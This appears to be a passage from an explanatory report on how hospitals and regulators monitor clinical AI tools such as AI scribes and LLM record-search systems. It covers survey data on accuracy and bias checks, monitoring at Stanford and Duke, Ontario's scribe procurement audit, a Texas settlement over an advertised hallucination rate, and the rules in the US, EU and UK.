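An LLM judge can check every note and so collect data on small groups faster, but its own error rates may differ by group. Suppose 2% of statements are fabricated in both ordinary and interpreted visits, and the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of supported statements in ordinary visits and 5% in interpreted ones, perhaps because a transcript in two languages is harder to follow. The judge would then flag 4.7% of statements in ordinary visits and 6.7% in interpreted ones, even though the fabrication rates are the same. The correction for false alarms and misses removes this gap only if the hospital measures the judge's error rates separately for interpreted visits. Reviewers read 52 interpreted notes each month, which at about 30 statements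 per note would provide about 1,500 labelled statements for measuring those rates.

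## Who monitors these tools in practice, and what do the rules require?

US hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to check a clinical AI tool after it goes live. The best national evidence on how many do comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. Its latest figures on checking cover only predictive models and are a year older than its latest figures on use.

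### How many hospitals check

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI in the 2025 survey, which ran from April to October. Ambient scribes were the most common use (73%), and 34% of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients. The paper gives the share using predictive AI as 66% in its text and 69% in its table.

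*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the share of US hospitals using generative AI built into their record system at 31.5% in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 was 61%.

For checking, the newest figures come from the 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI:

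| Type of check | Did it for at least a few models | Did it for all or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report doing checks answered "don't know" rather than "no", even though the person answering was the one who knew most about the hospital's technology. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, about 41% of all hospitals both used it and monitored most of their models after deployment.

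The figures had improved since 2023, when 63% of users checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% checked them for bias. Nong and colleagues' earlier analysis of the 2023 data, which MedTech Dive summarises, found that 61% of users evaluated their models for accuracy. Chang and colleagues put the 2023 figure at 80% when users who checked only a few models are included.

Using the 2024 data and a slightly broader definition of a user, Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals did all three checks for most of their models, and 32.6% did none of them for most. Their tables imply that nearly a quarter of the hospitals already using both predictive and generative AI did none of the checks for most of their models. Hospitals that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely than those that did only one to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to use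 it within the next year. This may be because the most careful hospitals were waiting for better evidence.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to check their models for accuracy and bias. So were hospitals that didn't use the leading record vendor. The 2023 analysis suggested several possible reasons, including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that the checks aren't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

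Monitoring matters more now that AI scribes have spread beyond large hospitals. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but about as likely to use generative AI. Some are therefore adopting scribes despite having little experience checking any kind of model.

A hospital could also answer "yes" in the survey whether it reviewed a model once or compared its sensitivity across patient groups every month. The answer doesn't show how many cases staff reviewed, which groups they compared or whether they changed anything. One person answers for the whole hospital, and only about half of hospitals responded. In 2024, 74% of users said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. When several bodies share this responsibility,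 each can easily assume that another is monitoring the model.

### Stanford's framework and ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care's framework avoids this by assigning responsibility in advance. Keyes and colleagues want a monitoring plan to specify when someone will review each metric, who must act if it changes and what that person will do.

The framework has three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs without errors, including after changes to other hospital systems. Performance covers whether its output stays accurate, and impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. For an AI scribe, the measures might be the share of visits that produce no note, the number of fabrications per note and the time doctors save. The number of fabrications per note could double while the other two measures stayed good.

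Stanford applies the framework to ChatEHR, a system it built that lets language models work with a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automations, which perform fixed tasks such as finding patients who might be suited to hospice care, and a chat tool for open-ended questions.

Each new automation has a test set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Staff rerun the test whenever the underlying model changes. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records, which can reveal that the software has stopped retrieving part of the file. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated, and 20% of the patients they confirmed received a referral. Some older automations have no performance figure because Stanford launched them before it consistently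 collected feedback.

The chat tool is harder to monitor because users can ask it anything. Stanford therefore sampled 10% of its conversations from September to December 2025 and used software adapted from VeriFact to check the 719 summaries in the sample. On average, a summary had 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. The averages were similar in a July pilot of 447 summaries, at 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies.

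Executives saw the pilot results in August 2025 and approved the wider launch. Stanford asked users to watch a training video that stressed verifying the output. The decision to launch is defensible for a tool that helps clinicians search a record, but it depends heavily on clinicians actually checking the output.

User feedback would have made performance look much better. Only about 5% of users leave any, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. The published error rates combine all patients, so they can't show whether summaries are worse for some groups.

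### Scout at Duke

Duke University Health System built a similar tool, Scout, which attaches a citation to every claim so that the user can open the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with Scout between September 2025 and August 2026.

In an earlier randomised trial, reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no fabricated content, but the true rate could still be about 1.6% of claims. If Stanford's summaries contained 60 statements each, like those at Mount Sinai, 0.73 hallucinations per summary would be 1.2% of statements. The two tools could therefore be about equally reliable.

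One of two faults Duke found while testing Scout in the spring of 2026 involved medicines. When a note described a dose in words, the model sometimes misread it and added up the amounts incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task so that the model copied medication details word for word and did not calculate doses, then extended the rule to every Scout user. No affected text had entered a patient's chart.

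The other fault was in the software that gathers evidence from the record. If it failed at the wrong moment, Scout could in principle write an answer with no evidence. Duke moved the check for evidence to just before Scout answers and added two tests that run before every new release. It also added an error-reporting form inside the tool to replace informal complaints.

Users can save an instruction for reuse, and Duke asks for more evidence as more people use it:

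| Number of users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| One | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added to the criteria and a central review |
| Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, then continuing automated fact-checks and audits by an LLM judge |

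By August 2026, users had saved 752 instructions, and two had completed the final stage. The thresholds are also fairly weak statistically. A task that is accurate only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of passing five cases in a row, and 30 perfect runs would only rule out an error rate above about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Still, the system requires more checking when an error could reach more people, and it logs every use, so staff can search the records when they find a fault.

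### What monitoring costs and what it changes

Running the models is cheap. ChatEHR's chat tool costs Stanford about $1,500 a month in model fees, or $0.16 per query. At Duke, the median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September.

Stanford values an hour of a physician's time at $120. At that rate, the 83 hours of monthly note review in the scheme for monitoring a scribe would cost about $10,000, more than six times the chat tool's model fees. Stanford estimates that the chat tool saves $2.2 million a year in staff time, which would easily cover such a review, but the estimate assumes that each query saves ten minutes, which Stanford did not measure.

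The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. It says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. In radiology, Stanford HAI found that most deployed systems lack robust performance monitoring.

Published cases of a hospital withdrawing a tool are rare. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes one from April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused a surge in false alarms. Such a surge is much easier to notice than a rise in fabrications or a subgroup gap.

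### Monitoring a capability instead of each tool

A hospital may use language models for dozens of tasks and can't review all of them in depth. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the abilities that tasks share, such as summarising or translating, and pooling the results.

They argue that the two kinds of model tend to fail for different reasons. Developers train a sepsis model on one population for one task, so its accuracy will tend to fall as the patient population changes. A general language model was never trained for a particular hospital task, so the same decline isn't inevitable. Its failures are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or unusual inputs, and one weakness can affect every task that relies on the same ability.

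In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each type of document, but too rarely to see a pattern in any one type. When the hospital combines the reviewers' reports, it finds that the errors happen when the input is too long, and one fix works for all three tools.

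A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose reviewers check 500 outputs a month from each of three tools and normally find missing information in 10 outputs per tool. If they find 15 in one tool, chance could easily explain it, since a count that high would occur in about 8% of months even with no real change. If they find 15 in all three, the total is 45 instead of 30, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

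Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one tool, just as pooling hospitals can hide a local subgroup gap. "Summarising" may be too broad a category, because condensing a ten-minute conversation and condensing ten years of records can fail in different ways. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and warn that staff may write private prompts that the hospital doesn't know about. Their paper has no data from a hospital that has tried the approach. At Duke, however, a fault with doses found in one task led to a safeguard for all of them, which offers some support.

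### How Ontario chose its scribes

Many doctors work in small practices that can't run a programme like Stanford's, so they depend on someone else to check the product before they buy it. In Ontario they depended on Supply Ontario, a provincial purchasing agency, which created a list of 20 approved scribe vendors in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the agency chose the vendors and published the results in May 2026.

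Vendors first declared that they met a set of requirements. Supply Ontario then sent all of them the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The approved vendors' notes had these problems:

- **Fabrications (9 of 20 vendors).** Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, neither of which came up in the recordings.
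- **Wrong drug (12 of 20).** The note named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- **Missing details (17 of 20).** The note left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Six vendors had this problem in both.

Every approved vendor made at least one of these errors. Two recordings are too few to estimate any product's error rate, but enough to show that a product needs more testing.

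The scoring gave vendors little reason to worry about accuracy, which was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%). Controls on bias were worth 10 points (2%), while having a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could therefore have scored zero for accuracy, bias and system security and still reached 371, because the other criteria were worth up to 437 points.

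Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. It also let vendors produce the notes on their own premises. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores and to require bias test results in future purchases. It would also consider live demonstrations and ask vendors whether they could make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note.

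These changes mostly affect the next round of purchasing. Under the current contracts, the only check already repeated every year is a security report. Neither the auditor's recommendations on scribes nor Supply Ontario's replies include regular measurement of fabrications in real patients' notes, so a product could get worse after an update without the province finding out.

### An advertised error rate in Texas

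At least four large Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled the hospitals.

The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that for any accuracy figure it advertises, it will either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor verify the figure.

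A rate that low is very hard to prove. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe fabrication, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The company would also have to define "severe", and a narrow definition could lower the rate without making any summary more accurate. The settlement relied on ordinary consumer protection law, so a state can challenge a misleading error rate even for software that no medical regulator has reviewed. The settlement doesn't require other vendors to publish a rate.

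### What the rules require

As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the US, the EU or England requires hospitals to measure how often a tool fabricates output. Several address bias, but they mostly require disclosure or reasonable efforts rather than measurement of performance gaps between subgroups.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Fabrication rate in use | Subgroup gaps in use |
|---|---|---|---|
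| FDA device rules | Mainly manufacturers | Not required | Not routinely required |
| US transparency rule for record software | Developers of certified software | Not required | Disclosure of fairness checks, not measurement |
| US non-discrimination rule | Providers with federal funding | Not required | Reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination |
| Joint Commission certification | Organisations that volunteer | Monitoring, with no set rate | Bias reduction, with no set measure |
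| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| UK device rules | Manufacturers | No specific measure | No specific measure |
| NHS England guidance on scribes | NHS organisations and staff | Staff check each note, with no set rate | No specific measure |

Software that analyses a medical image to help diagnose disease counts as a medical device, so most radiology AI needs FDA authorisation. US law excludes software for administrative work and some record-keeping, and vendors generally sell scribes and summarisers as documentation tools outside FDA review. Some risk scores count as devices and others don't. The law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion and relaxed its approach to some tools that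 give a single recommendation.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA can demand further studies of a particular device, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep measuring accuracy by patient group. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

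Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply. This includes how they tested each tool for validity and fairness and how often they plan to repeat the tests. The rule doesn't set a standard the tools have to meet, and an AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a predictive tool.

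In December 2025, the health department's technology office proposed removing these requirements. It also asked for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, and *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) is the American Hospital Association's reply. A hospital that wants test results by patient group would do better to require them in its contract than to rely on the rule.

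Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a rule under that section has required them to make reasonable efforts to find decision-support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

A hospital could meet the first duty by reading a list of inputs. That would be a poor way to find racial bias in a tool like the cost algorithm, which didn't use race. The general ban still applies to such a tool, but someone has to compare its results by race to find the bias.

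California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The exemption relies on that review, which often failed in the simulation with primary care doctors.

**The Joint Commission**, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends continuing quality monitoring, bias assessment and confidential reporting of AI safety events. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification that covers monitoring of safety performance and reduction of bias, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The certification comes closer than the federal rules to requiring the monitoring that Stanford does, but hospitals don't need it to keep their ordinary accreditation.

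The EU's AI Act will go further for tools it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers will have to examine their data for bias, collect performance data throughout the product's life and, where appropriate, state how well the product works for specific groups. Hospitals will have to monitor how the tools operate and keep logs.

The Act originally set August 2027 as the date these duties would start to apply to medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to August 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would stop most of the duties from applying directly to medical devices. For now, manufacturers follow the EU's existing device law, which requires them to collect data on products in use but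 doesn't specifically address fabrication or subgroup gaps. A scribe that isn't a medical device wouldn't become high-risk under this part of the Act.

### Are scribes medical devices in the UK?

Published accounts seem to contradict each other on whether AI scribes are classified as medical devices in the UK. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England's April 2025 guidance directed NHS organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Stanciuc reports that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices.

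Whether an AI scribe is a medical device in UK law depends on what its maker intends it to do. Turning speech into text generally isn't a medical purpose, but suggesting a diagnosis is. Summarising a consultation is somewhere between the two, and the MHRA published guidance in August 2026 on where the line falls. NHS England's direction set a condition for using a product in the NHS, but it didn't make every scribe a medical device in law.

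Registration also guarantees less than the auditor's description suggests. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and for most Class I products the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules. The MHRA registers the product without testing its accuracy. Makers of registered devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but makers of AI scribes that fall outside the device rules don't have those duties.

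NHS England relies on vendors' own declarations. In January 2026, it published a list of 19 suppliers that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). The clinician is the main safeguard for accuracy. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check each note before adding it to the record and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct.

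Healthwatch England began researching AI scribes after people told its local branches that the tools were causing errors in medical records, according to its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The watchdog commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected accounts from the public to inform a national commission on AI regulation in healthcare.

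Patients in a separate study wanted audits and spot checks of AI scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*. Spot checks on random samples could measure the error rate overall and for visits with an interpreter, which a poll and complaints can't do.
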